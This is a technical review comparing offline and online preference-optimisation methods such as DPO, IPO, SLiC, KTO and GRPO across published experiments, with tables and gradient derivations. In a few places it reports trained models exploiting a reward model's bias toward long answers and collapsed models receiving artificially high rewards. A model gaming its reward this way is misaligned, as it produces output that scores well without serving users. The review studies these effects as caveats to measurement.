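Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, to summarise Reddit posts. The offline versions of DPO, IPO and SLiC learned from existing human preference pairs. For the online versions, the current model wrote two summaries of a post at every training step, and the larger PaLM 2-L picked the better one. Human raters then compared summaries from the online and offline versions of each method and scored them from 1 to 5.

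| Loss | Offline score | Online score | Raters preferred online | Raters preferred offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.46 | 3.95 | 63.7% | 7.7% |
| SLiC | 3.23 | 3.85 | 71.4% | 1.6% |
| IPO | 2.93 | 3.84 | 64.8% | 3.7% |

The order is the same in both settings (Kendall's tau is 1), but the gap between first and last shrinks from 0.53 points offline to 0.11 online, where SLiC and IPO are only 0.01 apart. A developer who chose DPO from the offline scores would have picked the best method for online training, but with very little gain over the others.

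The online order is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with samples of 91 comparisons for DPO, 63 for SLiC and 54 for IPO, or multiples of those numbers. If scores for individual summaries had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the gap between two averages over 60 summaries would have a standard error of about 0.15. All the online gaps are smaller than this standard error, while DPO's offline lead over IPO is more than three times as large as it. The raters also compared only the online and offline versions of the same loss, not different losses. Summarising Reddit posts may be too easy a task to distinguish the losses, since seven of eight tuned losses had nearly the same win rate on it in offline experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues.

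The settings may have held IPO back offline. Guo and colleagues used a beta of 1.0 for IPO, which gives a target of 0.5 for the gap h(y⁺) − h(y⁻). For SLiC they used 0.002. Their version of its loss is

max(0, 1 − β(h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)))

which keeps pushing the two responses apart until the gap reaches 1/β, or 500. So IPO had a very modest target, and SLiC had one it would almost never reach. These values came from preliminary experiments, but nothing guarantees that they suited the offline and online versions equally well.

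Training length also matters. Offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply around 3,500 steps, as the model overfitted the fixed pairs. Online DPO kept improving and overtook offline DPO after 4,000 steps. For the human evaluation, Guo and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of each DPO version, so they didn't compare online DPO with an offline model that had already deteriorated.

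A bigger problem is that the labeller changed along with the responses, from people offline to PaLM 2-L online. Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with PaLM 2-XS as the labeller, a model no larger than the one in training. The trained model's summaries scored 3.41, slightly below the 3.46 of offline DPO with human labels. Fresh responses alone therefore did not produce the gain, and much of it depended on a good labeller. Training offline on the old pairs with new labels from PaLM 2-L would help separate the effect of the labeller from that of fresh responses.

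### DPO, KTO and GRPO with the same reward model

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, avoided this problem by using ArmoRM to label both the offline and online data. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with DPO, KTO and GRPO. The offline responses came from a separate copy of the same Llama, so the offline runs resemble a single pass over self-generated pairs.

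Their online runs are what this report calls semi-online. The model generated eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. After about 32 training steps on these pairs, the updated model generated a new batch. More frequent sampling was slower and gave worse results. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4.1 as the judge, so the scores are not comparable with earlier ones.

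| Loss | Length-controlled, offline | Length-controlled, online | Raw, offline | Raw, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.1% | 25.0% | 16.1% | 23.0% |
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.5% | 14.1% | 19.5% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.1% | 12.6% | 18.8% |

Online training multiplied the length-controlled win rate by 1.3 for KTO, 1.4 for DPO and 1.6 for GRPO. GRPO went from 1.9 points behind KTO to 2.6 points ahead. Liu and colleagues report standard errors of about 1.35 points for comparable models. The change in the gap between GRPO and KTO combines four such errors, so its standard error is about 2.7 points. GRPO's 4.5-point gain on KTO is therefore suggestive but could still be chance.

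Raw win rates instead give the order DPO, KTO, GRPO in both settings. Online GRPO produced the shortest answers, averaging 1,529 characters against 1,828 for DPO, and the length correction moves it from last place to first. DPO beats KTO on both measures in both settings. Its lead over KTO is larger online, although the increase is within the noise, so this experiment does not reproduce the narrowing that Guo and colleagues found.

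Liu and colleagues also ran GRPO under unusual conditions, keeping only two responses per prompt so that all three losses had the same data. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which turns any two different scores into +1 and −1. It therefore lost one of its usual advantages, because it could learn which response was better but not by how much.

Offline GRPO was also at a disadvantage because its reference model stayed frozen. GRPO clips probability ratios, as PPO does. These ratios stay close to 1 when the reference is recent but drift further away throughout training when it is frozen, so Liu and colleagues had to widen the clipping band from 0.15 to 0.50 for the offline version. Part of GRPO's improvement online may therefore come from returning to the conditions it was designed for.

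### Online results from offline data

The online runs changed the reference model as well as the responses. Liu and colleagues copied the current policy into the reference at the start of each round, whereas the offline runs kept the original reference throughout. They use their main proposal, humanline, to test how much changing the reference can achieve without new responses.

The first part is frequent syncing: at each step, they calculate the loss, copy the policy's weights into the reference, and then update the policy. This keeps the reference one step behind the policy. If they copied the weights after the update, the two models would be identical at the next step and every log-ratio would be zero. They also ran an earlier method that copies the weights after the update, with a much longer interval between copies, and it performed much worse.

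The second part clips the log of each token's probability ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5 before it enters the loss, which keeps the ratio between 0.22 and 4.48. Suppose a three-token response has log-ratios of 0.2, −0.4 and 2.6. DPO would add them up to get h(y) = 2.4. After clipping, the last token counts as 1.5 and the total is 1.3. That token also stops affecting the update, so a few tokens with extreme ratios can't dominate training.

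With both changes, the offline losses reached length-controlled win rates of 24.8% for DPO, 22.2% for KTO and 25.2% for GRPO. Each rate is within 0.3 points of the rate for the same loss trained online, and the three losses rank in the same order as they do online. If this held for more losses, a developer could estimate the online order without running online training. For GRPO, online training took more than 12 times as long as offline training, while the humanline version took about twice as long.

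Syncing the reference model accounts for most of the gain, though it wasn't enough without clipping. The online improvement is therefore harder to credit to fresh responses alone. Updating the reference weakens the pull towards the starting model, as it does between rounds of iterative training, and a frozen reference may have limited how well the offline losses performed.

The gap between offline and online training closes much less on raw win rate. Humanline raised offline KTO from 14.1% to only 14.7%, against 19.5% online, and offline DPO to 20.2%, against 23.0% online. The offline models trained with Humanline gave shorter answers than the online models, so the length correction accounts for much of the narrowing in length-corrected win rate.

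The source of the data also matters. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B-Instruct with DPO on responses from two smaller models. Before this training, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 45.9% and a raw win rate of 35.5%.

| Source of responses | Ordinary DPO | Humanline DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, offline | 48.6 / 32.4 | 56.3 / 44.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, offline | 56.6 / 45.2 | 67.5 / 61.4 |
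| The model itself, online | 66.5 / 74.2 | – |

Humanline matched online training on length-controlled win rate with responses from the smaller Gemma model, but fell 10 points short with responses from Llama. Even with the Gemma responses, it trailed online training by 13 points in raw win rate.

Liu and colleagues found that the average log-probability per token that the starting model gives each response helps to predict which data will work. Training on the quarter of responses with the lowest averages, between −1.03 and −0.36 (typical token probabilities of 36% to 70%), gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. The model was unlikely to write these responses itself, so clipping removed more of their tokens and the model learned less from each example.

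The name humanline comes from the paper's explanation, which draws on prospect theory, a framework from behavioural economics in which people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Liu and colleagues prove that the clipped part of PPO and GRPO is a limiting case of a sampling rule that imitates this bias. Their experiments support the training recipe better than the psychology behind it, because they measure win rates and correct answers, not how people perceive a model's probabilities.

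On mathematics, the recipe needed different settings. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained with GRPO, sampling 64 times less often gave a significantly worse model. With humanline, the less frequent sampling matched fully online GRPO at 59.3% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. But syncing at every step made the reward collapse, and stable training required an interval of 12 to 24 steps. Liu and colleagues ran this test only with GRPO, so it doesn't show whether the order of losses changes on mathematics.

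### How fresh do the responses need to be?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied s, the number of training updates before the sampling model receives the latest weights. Fully online training has s = 1, and offline training never refreshes the sampling model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO at several values of s, and with GRPO only at s = 1.

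For mathematics, a checker compared each final answer with a reference answer. A random correct response was the chosen one, and a random incorrect response was the rejected one. For chat, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored responses to 1,000 real user requests, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard, with the judge in brackets.

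| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4-1106) | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4o) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4-1106) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | – | – | – | – |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | – | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
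| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

The headings of the two middle chat columns are swapped here relative to the original table, which probably has them wrong. Under the original headings, the error margins in each column have the format of the other benchmark, and another table in the same paper gives online DPO 62.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge. Online DPO beats GRPO in both columns, so the swap doesn't change which of the two wins.

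On MATH500, refreshing the sampler every 100 steps was enough to get the full benefit of online training. The differences between the refreshed DPO runs and GRPO are within the noise, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.3 points. The results were similar, and more precise, on Lanchantin and colleagues' own test set of 1,980 problems, where offline DPO scored 36.4% and the four refreshed methods scored 38.8% to 39.6%. The standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

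On chat, refreshing every 5 or 10 steps gave most of the gain, except on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, where DPO refreshed every 10 steps scored 7.4 points below fully online DPO. Refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable to use. The model goes through all 1,000 prompts in 32 steps, so it would train on the same responses about three times between refreshes.

DPO and GRPO are harder to rank on Arena-Hard. Online DPO scores 5.1 points higher than GRPO with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, but 3.9 points lower with GPT-4o. The 95% intervals don't overlap in either case. If the headings are swapped, both columns cover the same models and questions, and only the judge differs. A developer's choice between the two fully online methods would then depend on which GPT-4 model graded the answers.

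Some of the chat scores also look too high. After chat training, an 8-billion-parameter model won 83% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, but its accuracy on MATH500 had fallen from 47.4% to 35.0%. Lanchantin and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have exploited the reward model's bias towards long answers, although they selected checkpoints by length-normalised reward to limit this.

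GRPO learns from every response in a group, while DPO uses only two. Lanchantin and colleagues tested whether this mattered by averaging the DPO loss over all pairs of correct and incorrect responses to mathematics problems, and the results hardly changed. Combining this version of DPO with the GRPO loss made no substantial difference either.

How they handled the reference model mattered more. When they trained online DPO on mathematics without refreshing the reference, the responses sometimes became extremely short and the reward fell. They also had to raise Adam's epsilon, a small constant in the optimiser, to stop DPO from suddenly diverging. Two teams could therefore both report results for "online DPO" while running very different procedures.

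Lanchantin and colleagues did not include offline GRPO in this experiment because they saw no clear theoretical basis for applying GRPO to old samples. Their results show that online training beats offline training for DPO, and that DPO and GRPO perform similarly online on mathematics. Without an offline GRPO result, the experiment can't show whether the ranking of the two methods changes between offline and online training.

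### A tournament of online methods

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared far more methods in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. They did over 3,500 training runs on 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, using more than 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. Their abstract gives the number of algorithms as 17, but the results table lists 18. For each algorithm, they tried three values for each of three settings, chosen after consulting the methods' developers.

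The paper describes its DPO as online, collecting new preferences during training, but doesn't say this about IPO, KTO or SLiC, so those results may not be online in the same sense. The table shows win rates against the SFT model on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. The first number in each cell comes from a 2B judge and the second from a 7B judge. REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method, and the version with a baseline subtracts the expected reward. Best-of-N trains the model to imitate the best of several samples.

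| Method | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65% / 75% | 63% / 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% / 69% | 64% / 69% |
| DPO | 62% / 69% | 67% / 69% |
| IPO | 66% / 69% | 48% / 51% |
| Best-of-N | 64% / 68% | 52% / 58% |
| REINFORCE | 60% / 64% | 62% / 67% |
| PPO | 54% / 58% | 57% / 59% |
| KTO | 52% / 57% | 56% / 59% |
| SLiC | 48% / 48% | 49% / 52% |

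Spangher and colleagues name IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N as consistently the best, but IPO did well only on the summaries. On conversations, its win rates were close to 50%, so training hardly improved the model. DPO and GRPO did well on both tasks.

Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so its standard error is more than 3 points, and the standard error of the gap between two methods is nearly 5. The top five methods on the summaries are too close together to rank with any confidence, but the 18-point gap between DPO and IPO on conversations is much too large to be sampling noise.

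The judge adds another problem, because Spangher and colleagues estimate that it is right only 70% of the time. Suppose its mistakes are random and the trained model truly wins a share p of the comparisons. The measured win rate would then be

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

A true lead of 10 points between two methods would look like a lead of 4, which a test with 200 prompts would usually miss. No method's expected score could exceed 70% on this scale, yet GRPO reached 75%. That could be luck, since it is only about one and a half standard errors too high, or the judge's mistakes could tend to favour certain kinds of trained model.

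Some of the trained models collapsed into repeating the same fragment of text, and Spangher and colleagues warn that this sometimes received artificially high rewards. They chose the best runs by reward and ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary, and used the judge only after that selection. They also caution that a 2B model may not behave like a larger production model.

These results only partly match the earlier experiments. KTO again ranks below DPO, as it did both offline and online for Liu and colleagues and in most offline chat tests. IPO is about level with DPO on summaries, as Guo and colleagues found online. But SLiC, which was close to DPO in Guo and colleagues' experiment, fails to beat the starting model here on the same summarisation task. If SLiC was trained online in both experiments, its rank varies even between online experiments. Otherwise, the comparison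 again varies both the loss and the source of the data.

### What the contests between PPO and DPO can show

Early arguments for PPO over DPO relied largely on comparisons of online PPO with offline DPO, which differ in both loss and sampling. People still tend to treat DPO as offline. For example, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "still an offline preference method".

Liu and colleagues cite work from 2024, including a comparison by Xu, Fu and colleagues, as evidence that online methods can reach higher performance than offline ones. They also say that training DPO on fresh samples closes much, but not all, of its gap with PPO. Spangher and colleagues report that PPO had a slight advantage on several benchmarks in earlier work on open datasets. In their own experiment, which trained both methods online, DPO beat PPO by 11 points on summaries and 10 on conversations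 when scored by the 7B judge. This result is consistent with part of PPO's early lead having come from its data, but poor tuning of PPO could also explain it.

Guo and colleagues compared online DPO with reinforcement learning more directly. Human raters shown four summaries of the same Reddit post preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, reinforcement learning from human feedback 6% and reinforcement learning from AI feedback 3%. The rest were ties. Online DPO had the advantage of direct judgements from PaLM 2-L, while the other online methods used a fixed reward model.

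When Guo and colleagues used the reward model from the AI-feedback run to label responses for online DPO, online DPO still did better than reinforcement learning. But it won fewer than 30% of its comparisons with the version that used PaLM 2-L directly. They suggest that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from its training data. Changing the labeller therefore made a large difference even though both versions used the same loss and fresh responses.

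Another comparison, from Li, changes both the loss and the sampling. On GSM8K, an online version of GRPO scored 32.5% with a 0.5B-parameter model, slightly below the best offline methods, and cost 46 times as much. With a 1.5B model it reached 58.0%, 3.6 points above supervised fine-tuning and the largest gain of any method at that size. Li suggests that the larger model solved enough problems to learn from its own correct answers. Online DPO could also have learned from such answers, so GRPO's win over offline methods doesn't show that its loss is better.

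The effect of fresh sampling also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO on the model's own responses beat DPO on other responses by 5.7 points in mathematics and 7.0 in coding, but lost by 2.9 points in creative writing and 3.3 in personal recommendations. If online PPO beats offline DPO on coding, fresh sampling could therefore account for the whole difference, while on creative writing it could mask an advantage of PPO's loss function.

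The number of labels can also matter. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO on a protein-structure model and found almost no difference with 100 scored samples. With 1,000, online DPO averaged 0.71 on TM-score, which measures how closely a predicted structure matches the target. Offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every sample count tested. The experiment used one protein and five seeds, so it is weak evidence about chat models, but it shows how an experiment with few labels could miss an online advantage that appears with more.

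PPO's own design is still changing, too. Standard PPO limits how far each update moves from the current policy and also penalises distance from the starting model. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that these two limits increasingly conflict as training moves the policy away from its start. They combine them into a single reference model

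π₀(y)^α · π_t(y)^(1−α)

where π_t is the current policy and α is the weight on the starting model. This is the same kind of mixture that INPO uses between rounds.

On Anthropic's helpfulness task, the change raised PPO's win rate against the starting model from 80.9% to 88.4%, or to 90.4% with the usual clipping kept. The new versions beat standard PPO in 59% and 60% of direct comparisons. Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged responses to 1,000 test prompts, so the improvement is well outside the sampling noise. The result of comparing DPO with "PPO" could therefore depend on which reference the PPO version uses. He and colleagues also turn the mixture into a simpler method, DAR, which trains on the model's own responses and gives more weight to higher-reward responses. They report that it outperforms both reinforcement learning and online preference losses.

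None of the experiments by Guo, Liu, Lanchantin, Spangher and their colleagues includes SimPO or ORPO. This matters because SimPO often leads the offline chat rankings, and results for the other losses are a poor guide to how it would do online. Liu and colleagues note that neither of their humanline changes can apply to SimPO, because both need a reference model, which SimPO doesn't use.

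## Why does fresh sampling make some losses equivalent?

In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, DPO, IPO and SLiC performed almost equally well online, although their offline results differed widely. A short calculation can explain this. The three losses push the policy in exactly the same direction whenever it equals its reference model, and frequently refreshing the reference keeps training close to that point. The result does not extend to SimPO or ORPO. It also doesn't explain why online training works better than offline training, for which there are several competing explanations.

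### One direction, different step sizes

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, wrote DPO, IPO and SLiC as members of one family:

f(βΔ), where Δ = h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)

As before, h(y) is log(π(y)/π₀(y)). The function f(x) is −log σ(x) for DPO and max(0, 1 − x) for SLiC. For IPO it is (x − 1/2)², apart from a constant factor of 1/β². f must slope downwards at zero so that training begins by favouring the chosen response.

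Write g(y) for the gradient of log π(y), which is the direction in the model's weights that makes y more likely. The gradient of the loss for one pair is then

β · f′(βΔ) · (g(y⁺) − g(y⁻))

The choice of loss affects only the coefficient in the gradient. When the policy and the reference coincide, h(y) is zero for every response, so Δ is zero for every pair and the coefficient is βf′(0) throughout the batch. The losses then produce updates in the same direction that differ only in size. KTO's update also has this direction if its baseline z is zero and each batch contains both responses of every pair with equal weight.

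At a beta of 0.1, the constant factor in the gradient is −0.05 for DPO, −0.1 for SLiC and −10 for IPO. With plain gradient descent, IPO would take steps 200 times as large as DPO's. Most teams use the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so the constant factor mostly cancels.

The losses agree less closely as the policy moves away from its reference. The table shows the weight each loss gives a pair, relative to the weight it gives a pair at the starting point.

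| βΔ | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.24 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.36 | −2 | 0 |

When βΔ is 0.5, IPO has reached its target and no longer updates on the pair, while SLiC still widens the gap between the two responses at full strength. At 1.5, SLiC has stopped, DPO still widens the gap weakly, and IPO narrows it. With a β of 0.1, βΔ reaches 0.5 when Δ is 5. For a chosen response of 300 tokens, raising each token's probability by less than 2% is enough to reach that value if the rejected response's probability stays the same, so training can quickly leave the region where the losses agree.

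The table also reflects IPO's stronger regularisation at equal betas. Near Δ = 0, DPO's weight falls as 1 − βΔ/2 and IPO's as 1 − 2βΔ, so IPO regularises four times as strongly. Tang and colleagues define IPO with a target twice as large, which reduces the factor to two. In their offline summarisation experiments, IPO did best at a beta of about 1 and DPO at about 10. With beta tuned, all six losses they tried reached similar peak win rates at similar KL divergences. Poorly matched betas may therefore explain part of the offline spread between these losses, which would leave less real difference for online training to remove.

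### Two fresh samples give the gradient of the win rate

The shared direction has a simple meaning when both responses come from the current policy. Let y and y′ be two independent samples, and let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that the judge prefers y. Averaging over the samples and the label gives

E[g(y⁺) − g(y⁻)] = E[(2p(y ≻ y′) − 1)(g(y) − g(y′))] = 4 · E[p(y ≻ y′) g(y)] = 4∇W

W is the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. In the middle step, each sample contributes the same amount because the samples are interchangeable, and g(y) averages to zero over the policy's own samples because probabilities always sum to one.

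Suppose a policy chooses between A and B with equal probability, and judges prefer A 80% of the time. A single parameter, the log-odds of A, controls the policy. Half of all sampled pairs contain the same response twice and contribute nothing to the update. In the other half, the update is +1 when A wins and −1 when B wins, so the average over all pairs is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3. Against a frozen copy of the policy, A wins 65% of the time and B wins 35%. Raising the log-odds of A increases the policy's win rate against that copy at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.075. The average update is four times this rate.

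Many pipelines train on the best and worst of several samples instead of two random ones. This gives extreme responses more influence, so the average gradient is no longer exactly the gradient of W. At the reference point, however, the gradients of the different losses still point in the same direction.

### What breaks the equivalence

A fixed reference breaks it, because Δ then grows throughout training. IPO is a special case. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, proved that its average gradient on fresh samples always points towards a higher value of

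W − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

even far from the reference. The reason is that IPO's squared term, averaged over fresh samples, has a gradient proportional to that of the KL divergence. On a fixed dataset, the same term only controls how far the policy moves on the responses in the data.

Online DPO has no such property, so the two losses can converge to different policies. In the example with A and B, with a fixed uniform reference and a beta of 1, DPO gives A 80% of the probability and IPO gives it only 57%. Calandriello and colleagues showed that with two responses, the final policies always differ unless the judge has no preference. With more responses, Chen, He and colleagues proved that DPO still has a single optimum for a given source of data, but this optimum generally has no explicit formula when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

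Calandriello and colleagues also compared the online losses using a fixed reference. They trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise news articles, with a 3-billion-parameter preference model as the labeller and PaLM 2 as the judge. After tuning, IPO's summaries beat both DPO's and SLiC's 60.8% of the time, while DPO and SLiC were about level at 49.3%. Each win rate is the average of nine comparisons between three seeds of each method, with a standard deviation of 2.5 to 4 points. IPO's clear lead contrasts with the near-tie that Guo and colleagues found. With weak regularisation, however, IPO and DPO scored about the same, which fits the calculation because a small β keeps βΔ small even when Δ is large.

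Large steps cause the same problem as a fixed reference. If a team refreshes the reference once per round and makes hundreds of updates between refreshes, only the first update starts from the point where the losses agree. SPPO also follows the gradient of the win rate at that point, yet it finished 6.2 points ahead of DPO after three long rounds in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

When the reference is freshly updated but the responses are old, the losses still share a direction, since Δ is zero regardless of which policy wrote the responses. But g(y) no longer averages to zero, so that direction is not guaranteed to improve the current policy's win rate, and all the losses could lower it. Policy-gradient methods also need care with stale samples. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derives two principles for handling them: limit the size of policy updates, and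 deliberately shape the distribution of the training data.

### Why SimPO and ORPO are different

SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token. Its direction for a pair is

g(y⁺)/|y⁺| − g(y⁻)/|y⁻|

where |y| is the number of tokens. The weight on the pair depends on the gap between the two averages, which is rarely zero at the start of training, and there is no reference model that could reset it.

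Even if SimPO weighted all pairs equally, fresh samples would give 2 · E[(2p(y ≻ y′) − 1) g(y)/|y|], which differs from the gradient of the win rate because it divides each response's lead by its length. g(y) would get the same weight for a 100-token response that wins 70% of its comparisons as for a 200-token response that wins 90%. SimPO can therefore still balance quality and length differently from DPO, however often the model generates new responses. ORPO also normalises by length, but it uses log-odds and adds a fine-tuning term, so it need not agree with SimPO either.

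### Is GRPO the same as DPO?

When two samples have different rewards, GRPO's advantages are always +1 and −1, so the update before clipping is g(y⁺) − g(y⁻), the same direction as DPO's when the policy equals the reference model. *It Takes Two* (Wu, 2025) tested this two-sample version and found that it kept 98.1% of the performance of 16-sample GRPO with 12.5% of the samples and 21% of the training time. According to the paper, the number of samples mainly affects the noise in the gradient estimate rather than its average.

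Larger groups bring in a different weighting. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) considers K attempts at a problem, of which m are correct and n wrong. Without clipping, GRPO's update is

(√(mn)/K) · (average g of the correct attempts − average g of the wrong ones)

With 16 attempts, the factor is 0.5 when half are correct and 0.24 when only one is. GRPO therefore gives the most weight to problems that the model solves about half the time, whereas DPO at its reference gives the same weight to every problem with at least one correct and one wrong attempt. The paper calls the two methods equivalent "up to positive weighting", but their overall updates can still point in different directions because they weight the problems differently.

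The same distinction explains an apparent contradiction with *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025), which proves that GRPO cannot be reduced to DPO. Its algorithm, Opal, rewrites each objective in a standard form where possible and compares the results. GRPO has no standard form because the weight on a pair depends on the other responses in its group. Of 33 methods, ten, including DPO, share one form, IPO has another, and SimPO and ORPO share a third. KTO, like GRPO, has no standard form.

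These classes are a poor guide to training outcomes. Gaikwad counts two methods as equivalent if they order responses the same way and lead to the same ideal decisions, even if their updates differ. The table also groups INPO with DPO rather than IPO, although INPO's loss is IPO's squared error with a different reference model. Opal separates DPO and IPO, but they have identical update directions at the reference point.

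Methods with the same average gradient can differ in how noisy their gradients are. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that online IPO is a policy-gradient method with groups of two, where each response is the baseline for the other. This baseline reduces noise without changing the gradient's average direction, so training could be faster with a loss that uses both responses than with one that uses each response alone.

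Large reward gaps also make DPO differ from ordinary reinforcement learning. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a small reward gap d gives a win probability of about 1/2 + d/4, so raising the win rate also raises the reward. This relationship fails for large gaps, because a lead of 4 already wins 98% of the time and increasing it to 8 adds less than 2 percentage points. In experiments on safety prompts, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) found that larger reward scales moved online DPO further from the reinforcement learning optimum. DPO and GRPO may therefore agree when a checker marks answers right or wrong but diverge when a reward model gives widely spaced scores.

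### Why does online training win at all?

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed experiments on this question. The experiments used an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model as a stand-in for human judgement to relabel four existing datasets, on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between chatbots. The offline policies were trained directly on these labels. For online training, a separate 770-million-parameter preference model was trained on the same labels and then used to judge pairs of responses that the current policy had just generated. Both methods therefore started from the same information, and both used the IPO loss.

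Tang and colleagues compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, so that neither kind could win just by moving further from it. They used the golden model to judge each policy against a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts. Online training generally had the higher win rate at the same divergence, and its peak was higher on all four tasks, most clearly on summarisation and helpfulness. They tuned the offline runs but not the online ones, so poor offline settings are an unlikely explanation for the gap. Both kinds of training eventually showed over-optimisation.

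One experiment tested whether online training does better because it covers more responses. Every pair from an online run was saved and reused for training. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the run almost exactly, since the model makes the same updates. If coverage were all that mattered, training on them in random order should work equally well, but it hardly improved on ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data. A little shuffling did no harm, which agrees with the finding by Lanchantin and colleagues that slightly old samples are good enough.

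Higher-quality responses did not close the gap either. When the final online policy generated both responses in every pair, offline training produced a model only slightly better than the SFT model. In theory, IPO's optimum should have improved on the online policy. But the theory assumes that this policy could produce every possible response, and in practice it covers only a narrow range.

In another experiment, each pair combined responses from different stages of training. Pairs with one response from the SFT model and one from the policy after 800 steps worked better than pairs from the policy after 800 and 4,000 steps. Having at least one response close to the starting model seemed to matter more than having a large difference between the two responses.

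The third idea was that preference models classify preferences more accurately than policies do. Preference models reached 70% to 90% accuracy on their training data, while offline policies used as classifiers peaked at about 70%. But among the offline runs, accuracy hardly predicted the quality of a policy's responses. Online policies ranked the dataset's pairs no better than chance and still produced better responses than offline policies. Offline training also lowered the probability of the chosen responses, though it lowered the probability of the rejected ones more.

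*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Early in training, while the policy was close to its reference, this accuracy rose together with the win rate, but later the two moved in opposite directions. Lower loss on a fixed dataset is therefore a reasonable sign of progress only while the policy is near its reference, where online training with a refreshed reference tends to keep it.

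Tang and colleagues next replaced IPO with fine-tuning on the better of two responses, which does not push the worse response down. With fresh samples, the average of g(y⁺) alone is 2∇W, so this loss has the same average direction as the contrastive ones. Online training still outperformed offline training, again except on Chatbot Arena. But training on the shuffled online data gave almost the same results as online training, so coverage explains much more of the gap for this loss than for IPO, perhaps because imitating good responses depends less on when the model sees them.

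Increasing the policy size to 3 and 11 billion parameters reduced the gap only slowly. On two of three tasks, training on the shuffled online data caught up with online training faster than training on the original data did, so coverage may explain more of the gap in large models.

None of the five explanations accounts for the whole gap. Coverage explains part of it, and using data close to the current policy is still the most reliable way to improve the results. These experiments used older models, and the main ones used only IPO, so they measure the benefit of online training for one loss and don't compare losses.

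### The coverage explanation

*The Importance of Online Data*, by Song, Swamy and colleagues, uses a stricter idea of coverage. Offline methods need global coverage, which means no policy may give any response more than C times its probability under the reference model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs this bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

An offline loss is computed only on the responses in its dataset, so it doesn't measure what the policy does elsewhere. Suppose the reference model writes only A and B, with equal probability, and a third response, C, never appears. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0% has the same A-to-B ratio, 3, as one that gives them 30%, 10% and 60%. DPO's loss is identical for both, although the second policy writes C most of the time and has an infinite KL divergence from the reference.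 Online training would sample C from the second policy and penalise it.

Song and colleagues prove that both DPO and IPO can fail this way, and conjecture that other offline contrastive losses can too. Their remedy, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled samples. HyPO beat DPO on Reddit summaries and chat benchmarks, so fresh samples can help even without labels.

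The proof shows what can go wrong but doesn't establish how often it does. A real language model gives every response some probability, so C is finite, but it may be far too large for the guarantee to be useful. The shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues shows that training on the same responses as an online policy is usually not enough. This result doesn't refute the theory, because even all the data from an online run falls well short of global coverage.

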